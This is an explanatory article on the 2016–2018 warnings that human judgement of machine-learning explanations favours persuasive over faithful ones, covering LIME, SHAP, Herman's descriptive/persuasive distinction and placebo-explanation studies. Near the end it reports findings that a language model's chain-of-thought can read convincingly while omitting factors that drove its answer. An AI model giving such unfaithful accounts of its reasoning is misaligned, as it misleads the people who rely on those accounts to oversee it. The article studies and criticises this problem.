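# Early warnings that human evaluation of AI explanations rewards persuasion over accuracy (2016–2018)

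## How were explanations of machine learning models judged in 2016 and 2017?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science concerned with showing people why a machine learning model produces its outputs. Such a model gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer, and many of the models that predict best, such as large neural networks or forests of a thousand decision trees, have too many interacting parts for anyone to read. Researchers therefore write programs that produce explanations, such as a list of the words that mattered in a text or a picture with the important regions marked. Between 2016 and 2018, several researchers warned that if people's judgements decide which explanations are good, the field will reward explanations for being convincing, whether or not they describe the model accurately.

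### Two models and two ways to be good

The model being explained is called the underlying model. Its explanation is often a much simpler model that imitates it, called the explanation model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed treating every explanation of a prediction as an explanation model. They pointed out that a simple model doesn't need a separate explanation model because it is already its own best explanation.

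In the textbook chapter *LIME*, Christoph Molnar gives an example in which the model being explained is a deep decision tree that sorts YouTube comments into spam and legitimate ones. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. Molnar lists five versions of the comment with some words deleted. The probability stays at 99% in the two versions that keep "channel!" and falls to 17% in the three that don't.

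Suppose a user receives the explanation that the word "visit" identified the comment as spam. This explanation is plausible, meaning that a person finds it convincing or reasonable, because spammers do want people to visit things. But it is not faithful, meaning that it does not match what the model does. The word "visit" is in all five versions, including the three that the tree scores at 17%, so it cannot account for the difference in scores. An explanation that picks out "channel!" is faithful, at least for this comment and very similar ones.

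In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many researchers conflate plausibility with faithfulness, or never state which one they are measuring. When an explanation is itself a model that can make predictions, researchers can measure its faithfulness directly by running it and the original model on the same inputs and counting how often they agree. This measure is usually called fidelity.

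### How LIME produces an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any classifier, because it only needs to supply inputs and record outputs. "Local" means that it explains one prediction at a time.

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise: words for a text, patches of similar neighbouring pixels for a picture.
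2. Make many altered copies by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the underlying model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, higher the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which parts are present, allowing only a few parts to have a non-zero coefficient. Those parts and their coefficients are the explanation.

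Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the goal of the whole procedure as one formula:

$$\min_{g \in G}\ \bigl[\,\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)\,\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the input, *f* is the underlying model, and *g* is a candidate explanation model from some family *G*, such as linear models. The candidate with the smallest total becomes the explanation. The first term is a loss that measures how unfaithful *g* is to *f* in the neighbourhood of *x*, with π<sub>x</sub> setting how much each altered copy counts. For linear explanations it is a weighted sum of squared errors:

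$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *z* is an altered copy and *z′* is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros, one for each part present or absent. The second term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. It might be the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model.

For the spam comment, an explanation model that outputs 0.17, and adds 0.82 if "channel!" is present, reproduces all five of Molnar's results, so its loss is zero. An explanation model that uses "visit" instead gives the same output for all five versions of the comment. The best such output is about 0.55, which gives a loss of about 0.57 with Molnar's weights. Both models use a single word and so have the same complexity penalty, which means the "channel!" model is preferred because its loss is lower.

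The formula doesn't measure whether a person understands the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this, describing Ω as a measure of complexity as opposed to interpretability. The search has to score candidates automatically, and a program can't compute a person's comprehension, so it counts coefficients instead. Complexity is a reasonable substitute up to a point, since nobody can take in hundreds of weighted words at once. But it doesn't account for who is reading, and the same paper noted that readers differ. A machine learning practitioner may be able to follow a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while a layperson would prefer a handful of weighted features.

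For text and images, LIME's penalty is a hard limit. It is zero if the explanation uses at most *K* words or patches, and infinite otherwise. The user picks *K* in advance and, as Molnar notes, the software then optimises only the loss. Lowering *K* makes the explanation easier to read but can make it match the underlying model less closely.

Even a low loss guarantees that an explanation is faithful to the model only near the original input, and only in terms of the parts LIME can switch off. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why. The size of the neighbourhood around the input is also somewhat arbitrary. For tabular data, Molnar shows that changing its width can reverse an explanation, and recommends using LIME on such data only with great care.

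### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME both with and without human participants. For the test without participants, they trained models on book and DVD reviews, keeping the models simple enough that each prediction depended on at most ten words. They therefore knew which words a faithful explanation should include, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This test measured faithfulness directly, but on models that needed little explanation.

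In one test, workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between two classifiers that sort documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first scored 94.0% on the standard test data but only 57.3% on a fresh set of web pages, because it relied on quirks of the training data such as the word "Posting" from message headers. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such features, scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the web pages. Workers who looked at explanations mostly picked the second classifier, even though the first had the higher standard test score.

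The best-known test used a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made bad. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then the students saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations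 and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and afterwards only 3 did. The number who named snow as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25.

Human evaluation exposed a bad model here, although the warnings about it can easily sound like a case against using it at all. The test was informative because the researchers knew the right answer and could check what the students wrote against it, and because they counted a fall in trust as a success. If they had scored explanations by how much confidence the explanations inspired, LIME would have done badly on this task, and a method that highlighted the animals' faces would probably have done better.

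The study was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged. It also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Nearly half of the students had thought of the snow before seeing the explanations, and some of the others may have thought of it simply by looking again.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, later ran a larger and harder version of the husky experiment. They planted misleading signals in training data, such as a text tag or a blurred background, and asked 200 participants to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy. They warned one group that such signals might be present and did not warn the other. None of the three explanation methods helped the unwarned group. In the warned group, there was evidence that one method helped, but only when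 the signal was visible. That method measures how far a model relies on a concept that the user names beforehand. The study did not test LIME, so it does not overturn the husky result. But the husky experiment looks like a favourable case, with a conspicuous signal and two errors that pointed to it among ten pictures.

### People's own explanations as the yardstick

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. To compare SHAP with LIME and a third method, they told Mechanical Turk workers how a simple model behaved and asked them to divide the credit themselves. One model gave a sickness score of 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. SHAP's answers were much closer to the workers' than the other methods' were.

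Lundberg and Lee stated the test's underlying assumption that good explanations should be consistent with those of humans who understand the model. These workers understood the model because it was tiny and somebody had just described it to them. Nobody can run the same test on a neural network, because people could only guess how the network works, and agreement with a guess shows only that an explanation is plausible.

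### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation

In early 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* described two common ways researchers evaluated interpretability. Some showed that a system was useful in an application, or a simplified version of one, and concluded that it must be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited LIME's paper as an example. Other researchers declared a type of model interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then looked for the best model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

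They saw some sense in this notion, since humans are the right judges of what humans understand. But they objected that it leaves too many questions unanswered. It gives no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, or to tell whether an explanation that suits one application will suit another. They proposed sorting evaluations into three kinds instead.

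Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation in the real task with the people who do that task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors use it to diagnose patients and measure whether they make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim added that explanations written by humans should serve as a baseline. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. It is still uncommon, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review that sorts evaluations by the same scheme.

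Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but with a simpler task, so that laypeople can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed three possible experiments of this kind, which differ a good deal in what they can detect. In a forced choice, a person sees two explanations and picks the better one. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one.

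With the spam comment, a forced choice would ask people whether "visit" or "channel!" is the better explanation, and the one most people preferred would win. Forward simulation would show them the comment with "channel!" deleted and ask them to predict how the tree would classify it. People who had received the "visit" explanation would tend to predict spam, and they would be wrong. Counterfactual simulation would ask which word to delete to get the comment past the filter, and deleting "visit" would not work. Both simulation tests check people's answers against the model's behaviour, which a forced choice does not do. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat forward simulation as a way of extending fidelity to explanations that cannot make predictions by themselves, with a person making the prediction instead, and they credit Nguyen (2018) with putting it into practice.

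Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity or tree depth, and shows that a method scores well on it. LIME's complexity penalty is one such proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered these tests most appropriate once human experiments had validated the proxy, and in both of their examples they assumed that someone had already run those experiments. They allowed exceptions for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

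They also hoped to link the three kinds by putting the results of many methods on many real tasks into a table and searching it for latent factors, the hidden dimensions that make an explanation work. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) expected this search to give biased answers.

### How often anyone asked people

Formal tests on people were fairly rare. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed a reading list that the organisers of a 2017 workshop had compiled from the community's suggestions. Of 17 papers on the topic, 4 had evaluated their work with data on human behaviour, 10 had not, and the other 3 were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. The sample is tiny and they offered it only as an illustration, but a much larger survey gave a similar result. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in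 *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. They found a user study in 22% of the papers, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts, so about one paper in twenty used application-grounded evaluation.

In a third of the 312 papers, the only evidence for the explanations was examples that looked reasonable. These papers had no subjects or questionnaires, but they still relied on human judgement. The authors, and presumably the reviewers, looked at a few pictures and found them sensible.

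## What did the first warnings say?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word or arguing for the claim. He concluded that researchers were using "interpretability" for several different things, which he divided into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which answers the looser question "what else can the model tell me?"

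A model can be transparent in three ways. A person might be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Each part of the model might have a plain meaning, such as a decision tree node that stands for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Or researchers might be able to prove that the training procedure will settle on a single solution. Even a simple type of model, such as a linear model with enough inputs or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

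A post-hoc explanation is made after a model is finished and doesn't necessarily show how the model works. Examples include LIME's lists of words, written reasons, lists of similar past cases, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. Their appeal is that a developer can keep the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards. Lipton noted that people's accounts of their own decisions are also post-hoc, since we may decide by one process and explain by another.

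### Explanations that placate

Lipton cautioned against accepting post-hoc explanations blindly, especially when they have been "optimized to placate subjective demands". Developers who optimize for this may, "deliberately or not", produce explanations that are misleading but plausible. A team could do so without intending to deceive anyone, for example by keeping whichever explanations its users like best and never checking them against the model.

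Lipton drew a comparison with hiring and college admissions, where selectors attribute their choices to virtues such as leadership or originality. According to Lipton, journalists and social scientists had shown that these attributions often disguise racial or gender discrimination. He cited one newspaper article, about Harvard's treatment of Asian-American applicants. The comparison is apt in one respect, because "leadership" is a widely accepted reason that is hard to check. But it doesn't show that machine learning researchers were already producing explanations of this sort.

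Lipton raised the same worry when discussing European Union rules that proposed a right to explanation for people affected by automated decisions. He called it an open question how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". Because the rules also suggested that people should be able to contest decisions, he inferred that a useful explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and must come with some way of changing the decision if they are. For example, a refused borrower can dispute the statement that her debts exceed half her income much more easily than the statement that she did not fit the lender's profile.

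Lipton asked that papers offering post-hoc explanations state a clear objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. He did not conclude that everyone should use transparent models. Building them to win doctors' trust, he wrote, might clash with the longer-term goal of improving health care. He also did not call placating explanations unethical, as Gilpin and colleagues would in 2018. He ran no experiment, so his warning rests on the admissions comparison and a technical example.

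### Training a second model to write the explanations

The example has two models. The first is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take, and it plays a game. The second turns the first model's representation of the situation into a sentence about strategy. Its training data are explanations that human players gave, and its training makes those explanations as probable as possible. Lipton gave no formula, but his description amounts to this:

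$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(e_i \mid s_i)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is a situation in the game, *e<sub>i</sub>* is what a human player said about it, and *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the second model, with adjustable parameters *θ*, assigns to those words. The formula doesn't include the first model's rule for choosing actions. Suppose the first model jumps whenever a certain patch of the screen turns dark, but human players in the same spot say they jumped to avoid an enemy. Training then favours the sentence about the enemy and treats a true sentence about the dark patch as an error.

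Lipton credited this system to Krening and colleagues, but their paper describes nearly the reverse. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), a game-playing program learns from people's explanations, and no model writes any. Five participants explained how to play Mario Bros., and the program followed their advice a set number of times before relying on its own experience.

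At about the same time, a team that included two of the same researchers published a system that does fit the description. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, recorded 12 people thinking aloud while they played the arcade game Frogger, and collected 225 remarks matched to moves. They turned the remarks into a grammar that generates similar sentences for any move, and trained a neural network to reproduce the grammar's output. The network's input was the move itself, plus the frog's position and the map layout before and after it. Two programs that made the same move from the same square would therefore supply identical input, even if one had calculated the move and the other had picked it at random.

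Ehsan and colleagues then tested the network in two ways. On three maps, its sentences matched the correct grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, compared with about 20% at best for always using the most common rule. This measures agreement with what people would say, so the network could score well whatever the program's actual reason for a move. In the second test, people ranked three robots that played identically. One gave the network's sentences, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one gave only numerical utility values. People found the network's sentences more satisfying. But neither of the other robots gave a reason in words, so the test can't show whether people would prefer a plausible reason to a true one.

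The researchers acknowledged that a rationalization "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", and that users who needed more accuracy might need other explanations as well. They had a reasonable motive, since a literal explanation of such a program's move might be that it had the highest Q value (the highest estimated future reward), which is little use to a layperson. Still, they trained a system to sound like a person and judged it by people's satisfaction, which is very nearly the procedure Lipton warned about.

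A single language model can now both predict a decision and write reasons for it. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers confuse these two abilities with a third, identifying what actually produced the decision. Wang writes mainly about models that give accounts of human choices. Suppose a model predicts which gambles people will accept and writes that they are averse to losses. Its accuracy and sensible prose are evidence that it can predict choices and write sensible reasons, but not that loss aversion caused the choices, because a model that had been told the outcome could have written the same account from textbook psychology.

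Wang thinks researchers would get better evidence by changing the supposed cause. They could alter what counts as a loss in the gamble and see whether people's choices change as the account implies. They could also compare the model's reasons with reasons that another model wrote after seeing the outcome. If both look equally good, looking good is not evidence that the reasons explain the outcome. Wang extends the concern to chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, citing earlier findings that this text can be convincing while omitting factors that drove the answer. *Rationalization* was open about the gap between its sentences and the program's reasons, but Wang complains that researchers now overlook such gaps. Wang reports no new experiments and accepts that plausible reasons can be useful for communication or for suggesting hypotheses.

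### Who benefits from an explanation?

Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, raised a problem that remains even when an explanation is accurate. He listed eight purposes that transparency can serve:

1. A developer finds out how a system is working, in order to debug or improve it.
2. A user gets a general sense of what the system does, can predict its behaviour in new circumstances, and comes to trust the technology.
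3. Society becomes comfortable with the system's strengths and limitations.
4. A user learns the reason for one decision, such as a refused loan, and can check or challenge it.
5. An expert, such as a regulator, audits a decision in detail, for instance after a self-driving car crashes.
6. Testers monitor the system against safety standards.
7. A user feels comfortable with a decision and so keeps using the system.
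8. A user does something in particular, such as buying a recommended product.

For the last two purposes, the user is the audience for the explanation, but Weller named the deployer, the company or body that owns and releases the system, as the beneficiary. He thought the first six purposes broadly benefit society, provided the explanations are faithful.

The second and seventh purposes are hard to tell apart in practice because both can lead a user to trust the system. A questionnaire about trust would give the same result whether the user had learned to predict the system or had merely been reassured. Weller also cited experiments by Levine and Schweitzer in which lies that benefited the person deceived increased trust. Trust is therefore a poor measure of honesty, even between people. The same year, Herman made a related distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations.

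Weller wrote that even when an explanation is faithful, the deployer may have chosen it from a large set of faithful explanations because it served the deployer's goals. For example, a shop's model might recommend a kettle partly because the customer bought a teapot and partly because the kettle has a high profit margin. The shop could give only the first reason, "Because you bought a teapot", because it is the one that helps sell the kettle. That explanation is true of the model, and it would pass a fidelity test that only checked whether the teapot mattered.

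This is in some tension with Weller's own definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to convey a true understanding "without hiding important details". He compared it to the oath to tell the whole truth. By that standard, the kettle explanation isn't faithful. But applying the definition requires someone to decide which details are important, and Weller described practical tests of faithfulness as an open problem.

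Weller wrote that comparing an explanation with what a person considers relevant does not help to test it. For example, an explanation method might cut out the part of a photograph that supposedly led a system to classify it as a beagle. The cut-out should include the dog's legs only if the system uses them. Weller wanted a small region that still carries most of the information the system needs for its prediction.

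### The copy machine

Weller used a well-known psychology experiment to show that an empty explanation could soothe users. As he described it, someone tried to jump the line at a busy library copier. Requests without a reason succeeded 60% of the time. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised the success rate to 94%, and adding the uninformative "because I have to make copies" raised it almost as much, to 93%. Weller worried that a deployer might use empty explanations in the same way.

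These figures cover fewer than half of the people in the experiment, because Weller gave only the results for small favours. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a university copier and asked to go first with either 5 or 20 pages. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

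| Reason given | Small favour: agreed | Large favour: agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

For large favours the empty reason made no difference, as Langer and colleagues had predicted. They thought that people habitually grant requests that come with reasons, and start paying attention to the reason once the request would inconvenience them. If the same holds for software, empty explanations should work best where users have little at stake, as with a film recommendation, and worst for the medical and legal decisions that prompt most demands for explanation.

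The evidence is weak even for small favours, where the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that this 33-point gap has a standard error of 14 points, and considered the study too noisy to be useful. With both sizes of favour combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points. The data also can't firmly establish that the effect depends on the size of the favour.

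In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) reported a partial replication in which experimenters made similar but not identical requests at copiers. It did not reproduce the original result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests they were listening to the reason. The original team replied, in a passage that Gelman quotes, that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". This is a much weaker claim than Weller's conclusion from the study, that "because something" works very effectively whatever the something is.

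### Placebo explanations of machine learning models

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues later tested empty explanations on software users in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They built a prototype that recommended food and divided 30 people into groups that received no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Empty explanations seemed to produce about as much reported trust as real ones, though the researchers worded this finding cautiously. With about ten people in each group, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

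Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) lists one study in which empty explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they made human moderators, but not AI moderators, seem less biased. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Some received "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful. Fewer people followed the AI when given these explanations than when given none, so plausible explanations do not reliably persuade people.

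The largest of these experiments with human participants measured whether people could choose the more accurate of two models, a more practical outcome than trust. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them ten pairs of models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. For each pair, participants saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, along with bar charts of the features that supposedly mattered most, and chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings and tested both on New York, so the New York model was always the right answer.

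Each participant saw only one type of chart. Some saw SHAP values, and others saw the coefficients of ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of linear model. The placebo group saw randomly generated importances. Half the conditions used "dense" data with 19 numerical features, and the other half used "sparse" data with eight more. The figures below are percentages of correct choices.

| Chart | Overall | Dense data | Sparse data |
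|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6 | 52.6 | 69.5 |
| Random (placebo) | 54.8 | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Lasso | 54.2 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Ridge | 50.9 | 55.1 | 46.7 |

The placebo group saw random charts, which contain no information, yet did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspected that participants picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which closely fits the placebo group's scores. Without this group, SHAP would appear to have improved on guessing by 11.6 points. Its advantage over the placebo is 6.8 points, mostly from the sparse data.

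Even this advantage may not be due to SHAP. On the sparse data, the two models explained with SHAP charts had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46, so the better model may have been easier to spot in the SHAP condition. On the dense data, the two ridge models scored almost the same, so participants had very little difference to detect.

The ridge and lasso charts came from the models' own coefficients, with no separate explanation model that could misrepresent them. This faithfulness did not make the charts useful for the task, since people who saw them did no better overall than people who saw random numbers. The experiment scored people's ability to pick the better model, so it doesn't settle whether empty explanations reassure them.

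Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, applied a similar control to written explanations. They had language models turn SHAP values for energy forecasts into short narratives, and tested these on five tasks. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for lay readers, so people might respond differently. The narratives did not improve accuracy on any task. When estimating the size of a forecast's error, the judges were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with a narrative added. Overall, the narratives raised the judges' reported confidence, and a placebo control showed that the rise came from the presence of text, whatever its content.

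## What is the difference between a descriptive and a persuasive explanation?

Herman was concerned with explanations that describe the model less accurately than they could, and she introduced four terms to distinguish them from other explanations. These explanations differ from empty ones, which can reassure people without describing the model at all.

An explanation vehicle is the form an explanation takes. Her example is a decision tree with a depth of less than 10, which reaches an output after at most nine questions. An explanation strategy is the method for choosing one explanation of that form. Many trees fit under the depth limit, and the strategy determines which one the user receives.

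A descriptive strategy picks the explanation that is most faithful to the underlying model, out of everything the vehicle allows. A persuasive strategy accepts some loss of faithfulness in exchange for an explanation that suits its user better, perhaps because it is easier to take in or because it fits the user's preferences. In symbols:

$$g_{\text{desc}} = \arg\max_{g \in V} F(f, g), \qquad F(f, g_{\text{pers}}) < F(f, g_{\text{desc}})$$

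Here *f* is the underlying model, *V* is the vehicle, and *F* is a score for how faithful an explanation *g* is to *f*. The inequality alone doesn't make an explanation persuasive, since a programming mistake can also make an explanation less faithful than the best one. Someone must also have accepted the loss of faithfulness for the user's sake. An outsider who has only the model and the explanation can measure the loss but can't tell why it occurred.

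Herman began with three ethical reasons people give for wanting interpretable models: transparency, user trust and human comprehension. She tied descriptive explanations to transparency, or how much of the model's behaviour is visible. The most faithful explanation shows as much of that behaviour as its form allows. Trust and comprehension also depend on what the reader already knows and expects, so anyone who wants to produce them has a reason to adapt the explanation to the reader, even where this makes it less accurate.

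### A loan model and two rules

Suppose a bank's model uses four yes-or-no facts about each applicant: high income, low debt, home ownership and long employment. It approves anyone with both high income and low debt, and anyone with both home ownership and long employment. The four facts can combine in 16 ways, all equally likely in this example. The model approves 7 of these combinations and refuses 9.

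The bank wants to explain the model with a rule of the form "approve if this and that", using two of the four facts. This form is the vehicle, and it allows six rules. The table compares the model with three of these rules and with a rule that refuses everybody.

| Rule | Approves, but model refuses | Refuses, but model approves | Agrees with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income and low debt | 0 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
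| Home owner and long employment | 0 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| High income and home owner | 1 | 4 | 11 of 16 |
| Refuse everybody | 0 | 7 | 9 of 16 |

The remaining three rules also agree with the model in 11 cases. No two-condition rule agrees with it in more than 13, so "high income and low debt" is a descriptive explanation.

Suppose a loan officer has always believed that banks lend to well-paid home owners, so the rule "high income and home owner" seems obviously right to her. If the bank gives her this rule because she will accept it more readily, it is using a persuasive strategy. Refusing everybody already agrees with the model in 9 cases. The descriptive rule adds four cases to this and the persuasive rule adds only two, so the bank has given up half of the possible improvement. The loan officer will also make a new kind of mistake, because she will feel certain that a well-paid home owner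 with heavy debts and a new job will be approved, when the model will refuse him.

### Problems with the definitions

Whether an explanation is descriptive depends on what counts as part of its vehicle. Herman's example of a vehicle includes a size limit, so the most faithful tree of depth under 10 is descriptive even if a deeper tree would be far more faithful. Elsewhere in the paper, she treats limiting an explanation's complexity as persuasive. The same tree can therefore qualify as both descriptive and persuasive, and she gives no rule for deciding whether the limit belongs to the vehicle or to the strategy.

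The loan rule has the same problem. No two-condition rule is more faithful to the model than "high income and low debt", but a longer rule that restates the whole model is. A bank that prefers the short rule because people can remember it has accepted a less faithful explanation for the reader's sake.

LIME can similarly be descriptive or persuasive. Its strategy for text is descriptive because it sets a fixed limit on the number of words. If the software instead applied a small penalty for every extra word, it would give up some faithfulness for brevity, and the strategy would be persuasive. The two versions could easily return the same words with the same weights.

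The obvious solution is to choose the vehicle, and state the reasons for the choice, before anyone learns which explanations users like. Otherwise, a narrow enough vehicle can make almost any explanation count as descriptive. For example, if the bank requires its explanations to mention both income and home ownership, only one of the six rules is left, and "high income and home owner" becomes the most faithful explanation available.

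Herman also does not say how to choose between equally faithful explanations, such as the first two rules in the table. Since neither is less faithful, a bank that showed customers whichever rule they preferred would not be using a persuasive strategy by her definition. Her distinction therefore does not cover Weller's worry about deployers who select from a large set of faithful explanations. The tie also depends on all 16 combinations being equally likely. The rule about income and debt is wrong only for people whom the model approves through home and employment, and the other rule is wrong only for people whom it approves through income and debt. Among real applicants, the rule that describes the more common route to approval is more faithful, so two banks with identical models but different customers could have different descriptive explanations.

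Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argue in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention, the set of weights that some neural networks assign to the words in a text, can be an explanation without being the only one. But they grant that it is also reasonable to require a unique explanation, because if a network could reach the same prediction with several very different sets of weights, inspecting the weights does not show how its inputs lead to its outputs.

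A descriptive strategy also needs a way to score faithfulness, and a fidelity test won't work directly on a sentence or a saliency map because neither makes predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent, formal definition of faithfulness in the field, only tests that rest on unstated assumptions. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A printed list of all 16 loan decisions would be a counterexample, since it matches the bank's model every time but involves no reasoning about income or debt.

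A descriptive explanation is the most faithful one that the vehicle allows, which may still be inaccurate, even with a good score. For the sepia-toned "retro" photographs, the most faithful selection of patches is a descriptive explanation even though it misses the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg regarded some loss as unavoidable because every explanation approximates the model, and they urged researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of looking for a perfectly faithful method. Herman's definition fits that advice fairly well, since it only compares explanations with one another.

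Herman's use of "functional" is also confusing. Earlier in 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had used "functionally-grounded" for evaluations that involve no people, such as counting the branches of a decision tree. Herman sometimes uses "functional" for quantitative metrics, which is close to their meaning, and sometimes for how well people perform with an explanation, which is nearly the opposite. The ambiguity affects how to read her abstract, which warns that optimizing for "functional metrics" could build people's cognitive biases into explanations. If the metrics measure human performance, the biases could come directly from the people being tested. If the metrics are formal proxies, the biases would have to come from the choice of proxy. For example, a researcher may have chosen to count branches because people like small trees.

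### From "persuasive" to "plausible"

Researchers now mostly discuss this problem in terms of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg separated plausibility from faithfulness, citing both Herman and Wiegreffe and Pinter for the distinction. They noted in a footnote that plausibility is also called "persuasiveness", as in Herman. To show why the difference matters, they imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge.

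Herman never uses the word "plausible". Wiegreffe and Pinter, who do not cite her, took it from Cynthia Rudin and Mark Riedl. Rudin had described explainability as a plausible, but not necessarily faithful, reconstruction of a decision. Riedl, a co-author of the Frogger study, had valued machine-written rationales because they resemble the stories people invent to justify their actions.

A plausible explanation can be as faithful as any other, but a persuasive explanation in Herman's sense is always less faithful than it could have been. A loan officer who believed that banks care about income and debt would find "high income and low debt" plausible. That rule is also one of the two most faithful in the example, so it isn't persuasive under Herman's definition.

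A persuasive explanation can also be implausible. Herman's term refers to how someone chose an explanation, and that choice may fail, as it did with the bogus explanations in the Eurovision experiment.

In a footnote, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility from readability, which is how easily a person can follow an explanation. Herman counts changes made for either purpose as persuasive if they make the explanation less faithful. Examples would be pruning a decision tree so that a nurse can follow it, or redrawing it to agree with what the nurse already believes. Only the redrawing is meant to increase plausibility, so equating "persuasive" with "plausible" leaves out simplification for readability, the part of Herman's category that is easiest to defend.

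Whether a method's plausible explanations are unfaithful is an open question that researchers can test, because they can score plausibility and fidelity separately. They can't test whether persuasive explanations are unfaithful, because those are unfaithful by definition. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a set of experiments from November 2026, scored both properties for models whose training included guidance about which evidence to use. It found that two of the training methods could improve fidelity for some kinds of explanation, but less consistently than they improved plausibility. A third method could lower fidelity even as it made a model favour the foreground of a picture and cope better when a misleading shortcut changed.

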